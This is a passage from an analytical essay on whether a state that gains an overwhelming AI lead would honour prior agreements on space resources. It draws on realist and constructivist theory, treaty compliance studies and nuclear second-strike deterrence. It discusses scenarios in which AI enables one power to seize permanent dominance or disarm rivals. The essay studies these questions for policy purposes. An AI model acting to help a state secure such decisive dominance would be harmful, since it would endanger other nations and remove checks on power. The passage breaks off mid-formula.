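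Ikenberry describes this as giving up short-term gains for longer-term ones. He stresses reassuring weaker states more than any fear of decline, but the trade is easiest to understand if the leader expects to decline. The leader holds back while it is strong so that others may still follow its rules when it is weaker. He also argues that a larger power gap makes the bargain easier to strike, because the leader has more restraint to offer and the others have more reason to want it. Realists would expect a larger gap to make the leader less willing to accept limits.

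Ikenberry's main case is the United States after 1945. Between 1944 and 1951, at the height of its power, it led the creation of the United Nations, NATO and the Bretton Woods institutions for managing the world economy. Ikenberry acknowledges that it tried to bind other states while leaving itself as free as possible, and that the Cold War makes it hard to judge how much the institutions achieved by themselves. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's book but is skeptical of its central idea, "binding institutions". The United States also had a formidable rival in the Soviet Union, which tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, so American conduct is weak evidence of how a state with nobody to fear would act.

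The same bargain would be harder to strike among today's space powers, which include Russia and China. Ikenberry thinks institutions bind democracies more firmly than other states, and he attributes the limits of the 1815 settlement partly to the undemocratic governments that made it. Weaker states that expect the leader to decline may also have a reason to refuse, since they could wait and get better terms later.

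### Why a long future can delay a deal

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, is mainly concerned with states that wait for better terms. He objects that theorists of cooperation had used the repeated prisoner's dilemma to model the whole problem, when it covers only how states enforce a deal they have already made. They must first agree on which deal to make. The more states value future payoffs, the easier a deal is to enforce, but the more reason each side has to hold out for better terms.

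In his model, two states must choose between two possible deals. A deal is worth z a year to one state and 1 − z to the other, where z is x under the deal that the first state prefers and y under the deal that the second prefers. Going without a deal costs them c₁ and c₂ a year, and both discount the future at a yearly rate r. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in. If neither gives in at once, the average wait in years is

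(x − y) / (r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

In Fearon's example, x is 1, y is 0 and each state loses 5 a year without a deal. If the states discount the future at 10% a year, they wait a year on average for a deal. At 1%, the same formula gives an average wait of ten years. Better terms are worth more to a patient state because it will enjoy them for longer, and another year without a deal bothers it less.

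This result assumes that only two deals are possible. Fearon notes that when states can choose deals in between, some models predict immediate agreement and others predict long delays. But if he is right about even some cases, the five powers in the running example may take too long to agree. An agreement over the Sun's output would matter for as long as the Sun shines, so each power has a strong reason to bargain hard over even a few percent of it. They could still be bargaining when one of them pulls ahead in AI, and then the leader would have no agreement to keep.

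A shorter agreement might be easier to reach. Fearon finds that states settle sooner when the gains from cooperating will last only a limited time. MacAskill's Forethought essay cites a precedent from space: Intelsat, the multilateral project that built the first global communications satellite network. Its founders began with interim agreements and started to negotiate permanent ones five years later. According to MacAskill, knowing that the first terms were temporary helped bring in countries other than the United States. But a leader that disliked its share under a temporary agreement could honor the agreement until it expired and then refuse to renew it.

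Fearon also expects that states won't bargain seriously over a deal they think nobody could enforce. They might instead discuss how to make it enforceable, or sign something vague for political reasons. The Outer Space Treaty would fit the latter description because it doesn't define "appropriation", though its drafters may have seen no need to settle the matter in 1967.

Fearon treats the more powerful state as the one that loses less by going without a deal, and he shows that it is less willing to abide by terms that disadvantage it. An equal five-way split suits five equal powers, but once one of them is far ahead, that split becomes a poor deal for it, and an agreement that gave it two fifths would be easier for it to keep. The other four might have to accept smaller shares to get an agreement that the leader honors.

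Tingley finds that while power is shifting, war is more likely when states are more likely to keep dealing with each other. This fits Powell's declining state, which attacked only if it cared enough about later years. The patience that might make a leader keep an agreement could therefore also make its rivals attack before it took the lead.

### How likely the lead must be to end

Suppose that the five powers do sign the agreement and one of them pulls far ahead. A simple model, which none of these authors gives, shows how insecure the lead must be for the prospect of later losses to deter the leader from breaking the agreement. Let g be what the leader gains from breaking it in each year that the lead lasts, and let h be the chance each year that the lead ends. Once the lead ends, a leader that broke the agreement loses L every year forever. Let d be the weight the leader gives to next year,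 written as δ in the earlier formulas.

A cost of L a year for ever is worth L/(1 − d) at the moment the lead ends. Each year that the leader spends ahead after breaking the agreement, it collects g and runs a risk h of facing that cost from the following year. Every such year is alike, so it does better to keep the agreement if

g ≤ d·h·L / (1 − d).

If d is 0.95, L is 1 and the lead has a 10% chance of ending each year, the limit on g is 1.9. The leader would then keep its word even if it could gain nearly twice as much per year by breaking it as it would later lose per year to punishment. The limit falls to 0.19 if the chance is 1%, and to zero if the lead is permanent.

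The leader can have reason to keep the agreement even if it expects its lead to last for decades. If it would gain 0.5 a year from a breach, it keeps the agreement as long as the yearly chance of losing its lead is at least about 2.6%, which means an expected lead of 38 years or less. A more patient leader has even more reason to keep it. If d is 0.99, a 1% yearly chance of losing the lead gives a limit of 0.99, five times the earlier figure. But governments are often less patient than this. A president with three years left in office may care very little about a punishment that his successors would face in forty years. If d is 0.8, the limit for the same 1% chance is only 0.04.

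The size of L matters as much as the leader's patience. L could include sanctions, worse terms in alliances and widespread reluctance to trust the former leader. It could also include the loss of the rule's protection, as the Melians warned Athens. If a former leader had taken the others' sunlight, it could hardly appeal to the Outer Space Treaty when a new leader tried to take its own.

Assuming that the punishment lasts forever is generous, since states often forgive or forget, particularly when they need a new ally. If the punishment stopped after ten years, the limit of 1.9 would fall to about 0.76. That is still a fair amount of restraint, but a leader that wanted as much sunlight as it could get might gain far more from a breach.

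Acemoglu, Golosov and Tsyvinski (2010) find a similar effect in domestic politics in *Power fluctuations and political economy*, which models parties that take turns in power. The parties can sustain a larger set of fully efficient bargains when the same party is less likely to stay in power, because turnover encourages compromise. This contradicts the common belief that a stable ruling group makes for better policy, although they also find that distortions decline during the periods when one group does stay in power for longer. The parallel with h is close, but it leaves out the possibility, which matters a great deal in space, that a leader may be able to lower its chance of losing power through the breach itself.

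### When the breach secures the lead

In the model, breaking the agreement doesn't change the leader's chance of losing its lead. This assumption is reasonable for many agreements. If the leader refused to return a stranded astronaut or jammed another state's satellites, it would gain something, but it would be about as likely as before to lose its lead, so it would still risk being punished later.

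Taking most of the solar system's resources is different because it might make the lead permanent, and the others could then never punish the leader. The inequality uses the chance of losing the lead *after* the breach. If a breach cut that chance from 10% a year to 1%, the limit would be 0.19, however insecure the lead had been before.

The table gives the largest yearly gain a leader would forgo under different assumptions about the breach, with d = 0.95 and L = 1. In the third row, a breach that fails to make the lead permanent has the same consequences as a breach in the first row.

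| Effect of the breach | 10% yearly chance of losing the lead | 1% yearly chance |
|---|---|---|
| The gain stops when the lead ends | 1.9 | 0.19 |
| The gain continues after the lead ends | 0.66 | 0.16 |
| Even chance that the breach makes the lead permanent | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| The breach makes the lead permanent | 0 | 0 |

The possibility that its lead will end gives a leader only a weak reason to keep agreements on off-world resources. Even if those resources don't make the lead permanent, the leader may still hold them after it ends. A belt of solar collectors would still be producing power then, whereas a satellite jammer stops being useful once the other side learns to jam back.

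The table also leaves out the value of being ahead. Suppose being ahead is worth 1 a year. With a 10% chance of losing its lead each year, the leader can expect a total of about 6.9 in today's terms, while a permanent lead would be worth 20. The leader would therefore break an agreement to make its lead permanent even if the breach gained it nothing else and meant a loss of up to about 0.66 a year forever. With a 1% yearly chance of losing the lead, it would accept a loss of only about 0.16 a year. An insecure leader is therefore the most likely to break an agreement that prevents it from gaining permanent dominance, even though it is also the most likely to keep an ordinary one.

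This is a strong answer to the argument from decline, and it means that agreements on resource grabs are weaker than agreements whose breach would leave the lead uncertain. But it is incomplete, because a grab takes time and can fail. Suppose the agreement set a limit of a millionth of the Sun's output. Collectors that doubled every year would breach it about twenty years before they captured all the Sun's output, and a leader with a 10% yearly chance of losing its lead would have only about a 12% chance of staying ahead for that long. If the collectors doubled every month, this growth would take twenty months and the chance would be about 84%. A low limit therefore helps much more when the industry grows slowly.

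A breach could also shorten the lead by alarming other states into working together. If it raised the yearly chance of losing the lead from 1% to 5%, the limit would rise from 0.19 to 0.95. Other states might not be able to do anything effective, but a leader that wasn't sure of this would have to allow for the possibility that they could.

Agreements to slow down AI development have the same weakness. MacAskill suggests in his Forethought essay that the United States and China could keep one because they would be in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each would probably discover the other's cheating and could respond. But at the fastest rates of progress, he notes, a state might hope to leap ahead before its rival found out, and there might be no second round. He is more hopeful about limits on visible, gradual things, such as how much new power generation each country builds in a year.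 A country that exceeded such a limit for one year would gain an advantage, but probably not a permanent one, so it would still have to deal with the other country's response.

### The danger of setting a precedent

A leading bloc may also worry that its own members could later do to each other what they did to outsiders. Davidson considers this objection in his Forethought post on whether one country could outgrow the rest. He imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the world economy. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, 51 of them could trade only with each other and leave the other 49 far behind. Then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might prefer that nobody shut anyone out.

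Whether they would be deterred depends on how they value a larger share. Suppose that each person values a share at its square root, as in the earlier bargaining example, and that nobody knows who will be shut out next. A hundredth of the world is then worth 0.1. If the 51 stop after shutting out the 49, each member's share is worth 0.14, so they are better off for having joined. If 26 of them then shut out the other 25, the average value of joining falls to about 0.1, no better than leaving everyone in. If 14 of the 26 then shut out the other 12, it falls to 0.073.

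People who cared only about their expected share would join anyway, because joining raises it from 1% to about 2% no matter how many rounds follow. The objection therefore works best against cautious members who expect the process to continue.

Davidson gives four reasons why this argument might fail. The bloc might accept the risk, as coup leaders do even though a successful coup shows others that it can be done. It might share an ideology, such as democracy, and expect that no smaller group within it would find an equally strong reason to exclude the rest. Its members might use AI to make binding promises never to split. Or the leader might be a single country, whose government could stop half the economy from breaking away. He finds the points about ideology and government power especially compelling.

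Shared ideology does not reliably hold allies together. China and the Soviet Union were both communist states and formal allies in the 1950s, yet by 1969 their troops were fighting on the border, after a decade of accusing each other of betraying communism. A shared ideology gives allies a reason to exclude outsiders, but it can also give them grounds for denouncing each other. Democracies have a better record of staying together, but they have never had a prize as large as a solar system to divide.

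Binding promises would also weaken the realist case. If AI let 51 people bind themselves never to exclude each other, it could presumably let them make the same binding promise to the other 49. A leader could then make a credible promise before it won, which the realist argument assumes it cannot do. It might still refuse, but the others would know it had a choice and could treat the refusal as a warning.

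Davidson's point about government power is the hardest to answer. A single state could break the five-power agreement without encouraging its own provinces to secede, because it could stop them by force. The precedent objection therefore gives little reason to expect a leader to keep the agreement if that leader is one country under firm control.

This argument is stronger when the leader is a coalition. If three of the five powers shut out the other two, any two of the three could later shut out the third, and the weakest member would know that it was the most likely target. That member would have good reason to defend the treaty before the first exclusion, while the two outsiders were still strong enough to be useful allies.

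## The case that legitimacy and habit bind even dominant powers

A leading power that keeps its agreements because its lead may end is still weighing gains and losses, and its goals are set before it considers the treaty. Constructivists, another main school of international relations theory, think rules help determine what officials want and which options occur to them. They also argue that a dominant power can rule with less effort by consent than by force, which gives it a reason to act in ways that others accept.

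### How obeying becomes a habit

Hurd's *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics* (1999) gives three reasons people obey a rule: they fear punishment, they expect to profit, or they believe they ought to obey it, which Hurd calls legitimacy. Realists explain obedience by fear and profit, and their argument that an overwhelming AI lead would void earlier space agreements leaves out legitimacy.

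Legitimacy works through what Hurd calls internalization, in which a state adopts an outside rule and comes to define its interests partly by it. Obeying then becomes a habit, and breaking the rule takes special thought and makes people uneasy. Hurd therefore thinks it makes no sense to say that legitimacy shows its power when a state obeys a rule against its interests, because a state that has internalized a rule no longer sees a conflict between the rule and its interests.

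Reus-Smit (2007) adds in *International Crises of Legitimacy* that institutions help to make actors what they are as well as regulating what they do. An ambassador, for example, exists only because of the rules of diplomacy, and anyone who takes the job learns what ambassadors do and don't do.

The Outer Space Treaty could work on officials in a similar way. A state ratifies it and passes a matching licensing law, and its space agency trains engineers and lawyers to plan missions within that law. A generation later, a minister asks how to secure the ice in a lunar crater. The officials suggest an early landing or a safety zone, and annexing the crater doesn't occur to them.

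Earlier agreements may have helped form the leader's own values, which complicates the realist conclusion that, after winning, the leader would keep an agreement only if it had reasons of its own. Suppose the leader leaves four fifths of the asteroid belt alone because its officials would be ashamed to take it, and they feel that way because they spent their careers under the five-power agreement. The agreement is then unenforceable, but without it the leader would have taken more.

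Today's space law may not have instilled the values that would matter most. Officials have had nearly sixty years to get used to the idea that no country can own the Moon, but they have had no practice in leaving a share of the sunlight for others. A leader used to the 1967 treaty might hesitate to declare sovereignty over Mars but not to surround the Sun with collectors. If the five powers signed their agreement only five years before one of them won, officials would have had little time to absorb it.

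Moral conviction can also undermine a treaty. Hurd notes that people who believe strongly in a norm may break laws that conflict with it. A leader that saw one of the other four governments as a murderous tyranny might feel obliged to deny it a fifth of the solar system.

It is hard to prove that a state has internalized a rule. Hurd's main example is that states largely take each other's sovereignty for granted, which he thinks fits poorly with the idea that only force or profit upholds it. He considers five ways of detecting legitimacy, such as studying the excuses states give for breaking rules, and concedes that none is conclusive. A Carnegie Council review of his later book, *After Anarchy*, found its case studies unconvincing. In one, Hurd argues that the United Nations dropped its sanctions on Libya because Libya challenged their legitimacy. The reviewer suspected that the sanctions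 had just weakened over time, as sanctions tend to.

### Ruling people and running machines

A ruler that relies on force has to pay for surveillance and enforcement, and should expect disobedience whenever it isn't watching. According to Hurd, each use of force also breeds resentment, which makes people less likely to obey without force next time. He thinks coercion is particularly unsuited to work that needs creativity or enthusiasm. Winning acceptance takes more resources at first but fewer in the long run, which may be why powerful states try so hard to present their dominance as rightful authority, as Goodhart (2021) describes.

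A dominant state gives up some control in exchange for legitimacy. Finnemore (2008), in *Legitimacy, Hypocrisy, and the Social Structure of Unipolarity*, argues that because only others can grant legitimacy to a unipole (a state with no rival of comparable power), seeking it gives them some power over the unipole. A unipole often seeks legitimacy by building institutions, which develop rules and an internal logic that it finds hard to control.

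Finnemore's third limit is hypocrisy. Occasionally breaking its own rules can help a unipole reconcile its ideals with its interests, but doing so without restraint undermines its legitimacy. Crooked Timber's *Hypocrisy (Is The Greatest Luxury)* (2013) presents hypocrisy as central to Washington's ability to persuade other countries that its actions are legitimate. It adds that realists consider this irrelevant because they think American power is what brings other countries along.

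When the leader's power comes from AI, realists can also reply that the burdens Hurd describes come mostly from managing people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, workers can do the minimum, and administrators can deliberately lose files. If machines replaced all of them, the leader would need much less enthusiasm or loyalty from anyone, and surveillance would be cheaper too.

To use invented figures, suppose that other states' cooperation is worth $2 trillion a year to a dominant power, and that breaking a major agreement would lose it a fifth of that value and add $100 billion a year in policing costs. The breach would then have to bring in more than $500 billion a year to be worthwhile. If machines cut the value of cooperation to $100 billion a year and the extra policing to $5 billion, any gain above $25 billion a year would be enough.

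The realist reply is especially strong in space, where the leading power would have no inhabitants to govern. The states left out are on Earth, and their resentment matters to the leading power only if it still needs their help or fears what they might do.

Even if AI let the dominant power act without anyone's consent, that alone would not change what its officials think is right. Its foreign ministry might keep its habits if the same people still ran it. If AI systems took over the drafting and planning, those habits would last only if someone had built them into the systems.

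A ruler that needs nothing from its subjects may still want their approval. Hurd quotes the sociologist Max Weber on "the generally observable need of any power" to justify itself. But the ruler might satisfy that need with a flattering account of its conduct, which would be easier than giving back asteroids it had taken.

### Studies of treaty compliance

If legitimacy and habit matter, states should sometimes keep treaties they would otherwise break. In *On Compliance* (1993), Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states are generally inclined to keep treaties, partly because they accept that treaties bind them. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change an economy. They proposed clarifying the rules and helping states follow them, with punishment playing only a small part.

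High rates of compliance don't prove that legitimacy or habit binds states. Hurd points out that compliance looks the same from outside whether a state acts from fear, self-interest or conviction. He quotes Chayes and Chayes, who doubt that any calculation could rigorously show whether a state kept a treaty only when that suited its interests. Hurd thinks this goes too far, because different motives should sometimes produce different behavior.

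George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a more damaging objection in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). They argued that states comply so often because most treaties require little more than states would have done anyway. They measured a treaty's depth by how much it changes what states would otherwise have done. The deeper the treaty, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the more enforcement the treaty needs.

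A space agreement could start out shallow and become deep without any change to its text. In the earlier example, a leader's solar collectors pass a fifth of the Sun's output in their twenty-eighth year. If an agreement limited each power to a fifth, the leader would comply until then because it couldn't yet collect more. By the thirtieth year, complying would mean giving up four fifths of the Sun's output. An observer in year 27 would see a perfect record of compliance, but that record would be almost no help in predicting whether the leader would comply over the next three years.

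In *International Law and State Behavior* (2000), Beth Simmons measured the effect of one treaty commitment, Article VIII of the agreement that governs the International Monetary Fund. Governments that accept the article promise not to restrict payments for ordinary trade or run several exchange rates at once. Members could put off accepting it indefinitely, so she could compare governments that had accepted it with those that hadn't. Those that had were less likely to impose restrictions, which she attributed to concern for their reputations. She also found that governments complied more when others in their region did.

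Jana von Stein replied in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005) that the governments most willing to sign a treaty may be those that would have complied anyway. Suppose that 50 governments favor open payments and 50 don't, and that 90% of the first group and 40% of the second will keep payments open whether or not they sign. If 45 of the first group and 5 of the second sign, 85% of the signatories will keep payments open, compared with 45% of the other governments. The treaty will appear to raise compliance by 40 percentage points even though it has no effect.

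Von Stein used a statistical model that tried to account for reasons for signing that researchers can't observe, and concluded that the legal commitment itself had little effect. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005) that a treaty can attract cooperative states and still restrain them afterwards. They questioned the assumptions in her model and instead compared governments that were closely similar before one accepted the article and the other didn't. They found an effect close to Simmons's original estimate. But matching can account only for recorded differences, so it can't rule out that the governments that accepted the article were more cooperative in other ways.

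*When Preferences and Commitments Collide* (2009), a later study by Joseph Grieco, Christopher Gelpi and Camber Warren, is more relevant to a future leader because it considers governments whose preferences had changed. It found that Article VIII still restrained governments further to the left than those that had accepted it, which suggests that a commitment can outlast the preferences behind it.

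The IMF studies would not settle the matter for a state with an overwhelming lead, even if they did for ordinary states. Simmons argues that governments comply because they want investors and trading partners to trust them, and a state that far ahead might not need that trust.

The broadest evidence comes from *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). One of the researchers wrote on Democracy Without Borders that they searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. They combined the results of the 82 higher-quality studies. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Poirier and Hoffman advise policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that enforcement mechanisms could make other treaties, such as those on the environment,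 more effective.

By this standard, the Outer Space Treaty belongs to the group with the poorest record, since it doesn't regulate trade or finance and has no means of enforcement. But a treaty can fail to produce its intended effects even when every party complies. The parties to an air pollution treaty, for example, might promise cuts too small to clean the air. With a ban on orbiting nuclear weapons, compliance is itself the intended effect.

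Realists can point to the finding about enforcement, since enforcement would mean little to a leader that nobody could punish. Constructivists also get some support, because *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access*, a commentary, reports that Hoffman and colleagues suggest successful treaties work through socialization and norms rather than long-term legal mechanisms. If so, some of a treaty's effect could outlast its enforcement. But the data come from a world in which nearly every state has to worry about what others might do to it.

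### The United States after 1991

The nearest modern case of a state without a rival is the United States after the Soviet collapse. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Brooks and Wohlforth examine four outside constraints that scholars thought would limit it: alliances against it, dependence on the world economy, its reputation for cooperation and its need for legitimacy. They conclude that these constraints largely stop limiting a state's security policy once its power passes a certain threshold.

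In 2003 they planned a paper on how strongly these forces constrained the United States, hoping to explain why so many scholars opposed the Bush administration's unilateralism. They changed their minds when they couldn't make the arguments work, so their conclusion is harder to dismiss as an excuse for a policy they liked.

Brooks and Wohlforth agree with constructivists that the United States benefits from legitimacy, but they find only a loose link between breaking rules and losing legitimacy. In 1999 NATO went to war with Yugoslavia over Kosovo without authorization from the UN Security Council, and many observers later saw the war as legitimate. In 2001 the United States could probably have obtained explicit authorization to invade Afghanistan. It relied instead on a broad new reading of self-defense, which many states and lawyers accepted.

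Iraq looks like better evidence for the constructivists, because the United States invaded in 2003 without clear authorization and then suffered heavy military, financial and political losses. Brooks and Wohlforth reply that too much else went wrong for anyone to isolate the effect of breaking a rule. The administration barely consulted its allies on its new doctrine of preventive war, and many people came to think the war had made the world worse off. Even so, in June 2004 the Security Council unanimously endorsed American arrangements for transferring authority to an Iraqi government.

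Washington still got new agreements after defying other states over Iraq. Little more than two months after the invasion, it launched the Proliferation Security Initiative to intercept shipments of weapons of mass destruction. France and Germany, which had opposed the war, joined as founders, and more than 60 countries came to support the initiative. Brooks and Wohlforth infer that states have separate reputations in separate fields. A dominant state that broke its promises about asteroids might therefore still find partners for an agreement on pandemics.

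Dominant states can also change what others regard as legitimate. Brooks and Wohlforth draw on Wilhelm Grewe's history of international law, in which Spain, France and Britain each reshaped the law to suit their interests. In 1945 President Truman claimed the resources of the continental shelf next to American waters, clearly violating existing law. Other coastal states soon made similar claims, and the practice became customary law within about five years, helped by the fact that so many of them had a shelf to claim. A dominant state that claimed the asteroids would have more trouble persuading states that couldn't reach any.

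American power achieved less against the International Criminal Court. The Bush administration opposed the court and persuaded more than 75 countries to promise not to send Americans to it without American consent. Some 45 other countries refused, and about half of them lost American military aid as a result. By 2007 the court had more than 100 members. In 2005 the United States let the Security Council refer the conflict in Darfur to the court, although it could have vetoed the referral. Its opposition to the court was hard to justify because it had long supported war crimes tribunals for other countries' nationals.

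Brooks and Wohlforth conclude that the need for legitimacy is a real but weak constraint. They expect it to be strongest where states do the same things repeatedly, as in trade, because repetition makes rules clear and familiar. Rules about rare events are easier to dispute. A seizure of most of the Sun's output would happen at most once, so a ban alone would give officials nothing to practice. Yearly declarations of energy capture and routine inspections would have a better chance of becoming habits.

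Several critics think the book exaggerates how free the United States was. Simms (2011), in *Introduction*, summarizes their replies. Simon Bromley emphasized the spread of economic power to other countries, while Christopher Layne argued after the 2008 financial crisis that American dominance was already passing. Reich and Lebow (2017), in *Influence and Hegemony*, go further, arguing that American hegemony, if it ever existed, was a brief postwar phenomenon. These critics mostly dispute how much power the United States had or how long it would last. If they are right, the period is a poorer guide to a state with overwhelming power.

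In *Unipolar politics as usual*, Erik Voeten accepts the book's description of American power but objects that it leaves out how the lack of a rival freed other states as well as the United States. In the 1980s West Germany's chancellor, Helmut Kohl, accepted American missiles that most Germans wanted to postpone, whereas in 2002 Gerhard Schröder could campaign against the Iraq war without worrying about a Soviet threat. Voeten also sees no reason for other states to help Washington write its advantage into new institutions. A leader in AI might similarly find that no other state would endorse its new rules for space, but it could take the asteroids without their approval.

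American dominance in these years was also far from a decisive strategic advantage. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, the United States accounted for 46% of the world's military spending in 2006 but only 27.5% of its output. It imported about 60% of the oil it used, and insurgents in Iraq could frustrate its army, the best equipped in the world. Russia and China had nuclear arsenals that made an American invasion of either almost inconceivable. The leader in Forethought's scenario, by contrast, could disarm all its rivals.

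Realists have a fairly strong case that if outside pressure on the United States was already weak, a leader with far more power would probably feel even less of it. But Brooks and Wohlforth studied outside constraints and largely set aside domestic ones, so their findings don't rule out that American law or habits influenced American conduct.

In the version of her article in a book edited by Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2012), Finnemore expects a dominant United States to behave very differently from a dominant Nazi Germany or Soviet Union. When other states can do little to restrain a dominant power, its own character matters more.

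The United States annexed none of its weaker neighbors after 1991. A constructivist would say that hardly any American official thought of it as an option, and a realist would say that annexation wasn't worth the trouble. President Trump's wish to own Greenland fits neither explanation well. Ownership would add little to the military access the United States already had, and Denmark is a NATO ally whose territory American presidents had long respected. The balance of power between the two countries had barely changed, so the habit of restraint evidently depended in part on who was president.

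## Whether other states could still retaliate

Unlike Denmark, which could do the United States little harm over Greenland, Russia and China could destroy American cities even after an American nuclear attack. Strategists call this retaliation a second strike. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who study AI and nuclear strategy, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence has made it hard for states to impose their wishes fully on nuclear-armed rivals. A state that led in AI but still had to fear a second strike would not have the overwhelming power that realists assume.

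### What a disarming attack would require

Nuclear states scatter their weapons among silos, mobile launchers, bombers and submarines so that no single attack can destroy them all. The leader would have to find the hidden weapons, stop the orders to fire them and intercept whatever its rivals still launched. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* sets an even higher standard for a decisive advantage, requiring the leader to disable the arsenals of all other states at once without suffering unacceptable damage in return. Nine states have nuclear weapons today.

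AI could help with the first two tasks. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that AI-based intelligence work could locate missiles and submarines, and that autonomous weapons could knock out command posts very quickly. According to *Emerging technologies and the future of strategic stability*, sensors, AI and precise conventional weapons might together threaten mobile launchers without nuclear weapons. That would remove one reason for a government to hesitate to attack.

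Interception has to be almost perfect. Suppose a rival launches 200 warheads and the leader's defences have a 99% chance of stopping each one, independently of the rest. On average two get through, and the chance of stopping all 200 is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. To raise that chance to 99%, the defences could miss only about one warhead in 20,000.

Missile defences have fewer warheads to intercept if a first strike destroys most of the weapons on the ground. *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of the interview, discusses a first strike that destroys 95% of an arsenal. If the rival had 600 warheads, roughly China's total in 2025 by outside estimates, 30 would survive, and there would be a 26% chance that at least one got through the same defences. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think most leaders would not strike unless they were certain of success,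 and that AI cannot make them certain.

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the size of the prize that would justify the gamble. If π is the chance that a first strike succeeds, D is the damage if it fails and I is the cost of launching it, the prize must be worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π.

Leaving I aside, a 13% chance of success requires a prize worth more than six times the damage, while a 74% chance requires one worth about a third of the damage. The formula was meant for a Cold War standoff, and the paper assumes that the loser of an AI race would have no second strike, which is the point in dispute.

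The calculation also assumes that each interception is independent, but a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all. Suppose instead that the defences have a 99% chance of stopping all 200 warheads and a 1% chance of stopping none. Two warheads still get through on average, but the leader will probably lose nothing and has a small chance of being hit by all 200. The leader would struggle to find out which kind of defence it had, because it could not rehearse a disarming strike on the real enemy.

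### Whether AI could meet the standard

Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks a state with overwhelming AI power could block retaliation. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes his prediction that robot factories could produce thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Simple arithmetic lends this some support. If each interceptor had a 50% chance of stopping a warhead, 15 independent attempts would reduce the warhead's chance of getting through to less than one in 20,000, so 3,000 interceptors could defend against 200 warheads. If each warhead travelled with 100 convincing decoys, the leading state would need about 300,000 interceptors, which is still within his estimate.

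Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang also consider a decisive advantage possible. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they compare the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison supports their view less than it seems to, because thousands of local allies and a smallpox epidemic also helped the Spanish.

A better argument for the realist case is that rivals might not have time to adapt. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* observes that military technology has so far advanced slowly enough for states to protect their ability to hit back. That protection can take years to build. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), construction of the first of the new American Columbia-class submarines began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is meant to serve until late in the century. In *AI and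 International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) offer an illustration, rather than a forecast, in which AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030. By 2040 the field would have made a century's worth of progress, well beyond what the submarines' designers had to plan for.

Cost could affect other states' ability to retaliate as much as speed does. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. A country with weaker AI might then be unable to build countermeasures as fast as the leader builds weapons.

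James Fearon takes the opposite view in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND Corporation collection. He argues that even with AGI, states will find it "extremely hard to reliably escape" the threat to their cities, because a weaker state has so many ways to deliver a bomb. For example, it could smuggle weapons into the leading state's cities in advance, and missile defences would be useless against them.

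Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons are simple devices that nobody can hack directly, because they are not on a network. Submarines are also hard to hear through churning seawater, even for a very intelligent listener. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more vulnerable to hackers, but a worried state could give more people the authority to launch. It could also build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps stopping it. It could even threaten to blow up a hidden stockpile on its own soil and risk a nuclear winter, which would give the state leading in AI no missiles to intercept. Goldstein and Salib stress that such measures would make an accidental war much more likely.

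Patell and Guest, writing in February 2026, report that a then-unpublished paper by Coates also finds it unlikely that having powerful AI alone would give a state a decisive advantage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* argues that even with "wonder weapons," powerful states would face important limits in turning military strength into the political results they want.

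A list of technologies cannot settle whether other states could still retaliate. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh for the view that a superintelligence would have almost godlike powers, and suggests that people guessing whether it could disarm a nuclear state may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Goldstein and Salib reply, in effect, that assuming a godlike AI is a common mistake. The sceptics have the better case if the lead builds up over a decade or more, because other states' countermeasures need time, though some of the crudest, such as a hidden bomb, need much less. The leader in AI might therefore greatly reduce the danger of retaliation without being able to rule it out.

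### Attacking the leader before it is safe

States that expected to lose their second-strike capability might attack while they still had it, like the declining state in Powell's model. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the beliefs that make a race to superintelligence attractive also imply a greater risk of war between great powers. Realists who expect one state to gain an overwhelming lead therefore have to explain why the other powers would allow it.

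Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that they would not. They propose a system of deterrence in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, by cyberattack or, if necessary, by striking its data centres. Patell and Guest place them at one extreme on how likely a preventive war is, and Burdette and colleagues at the other. In the title of their 2025 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Burdette and colleagues say that AI "probably won't" cause the next big war.

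*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless. But the paper also notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962, and argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, more likely to end in war.

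Much of the disagreement comes down to what the rival believes. In Patell and Guest's model, the rival refrains from attacking as long as

p ≤ c / V,

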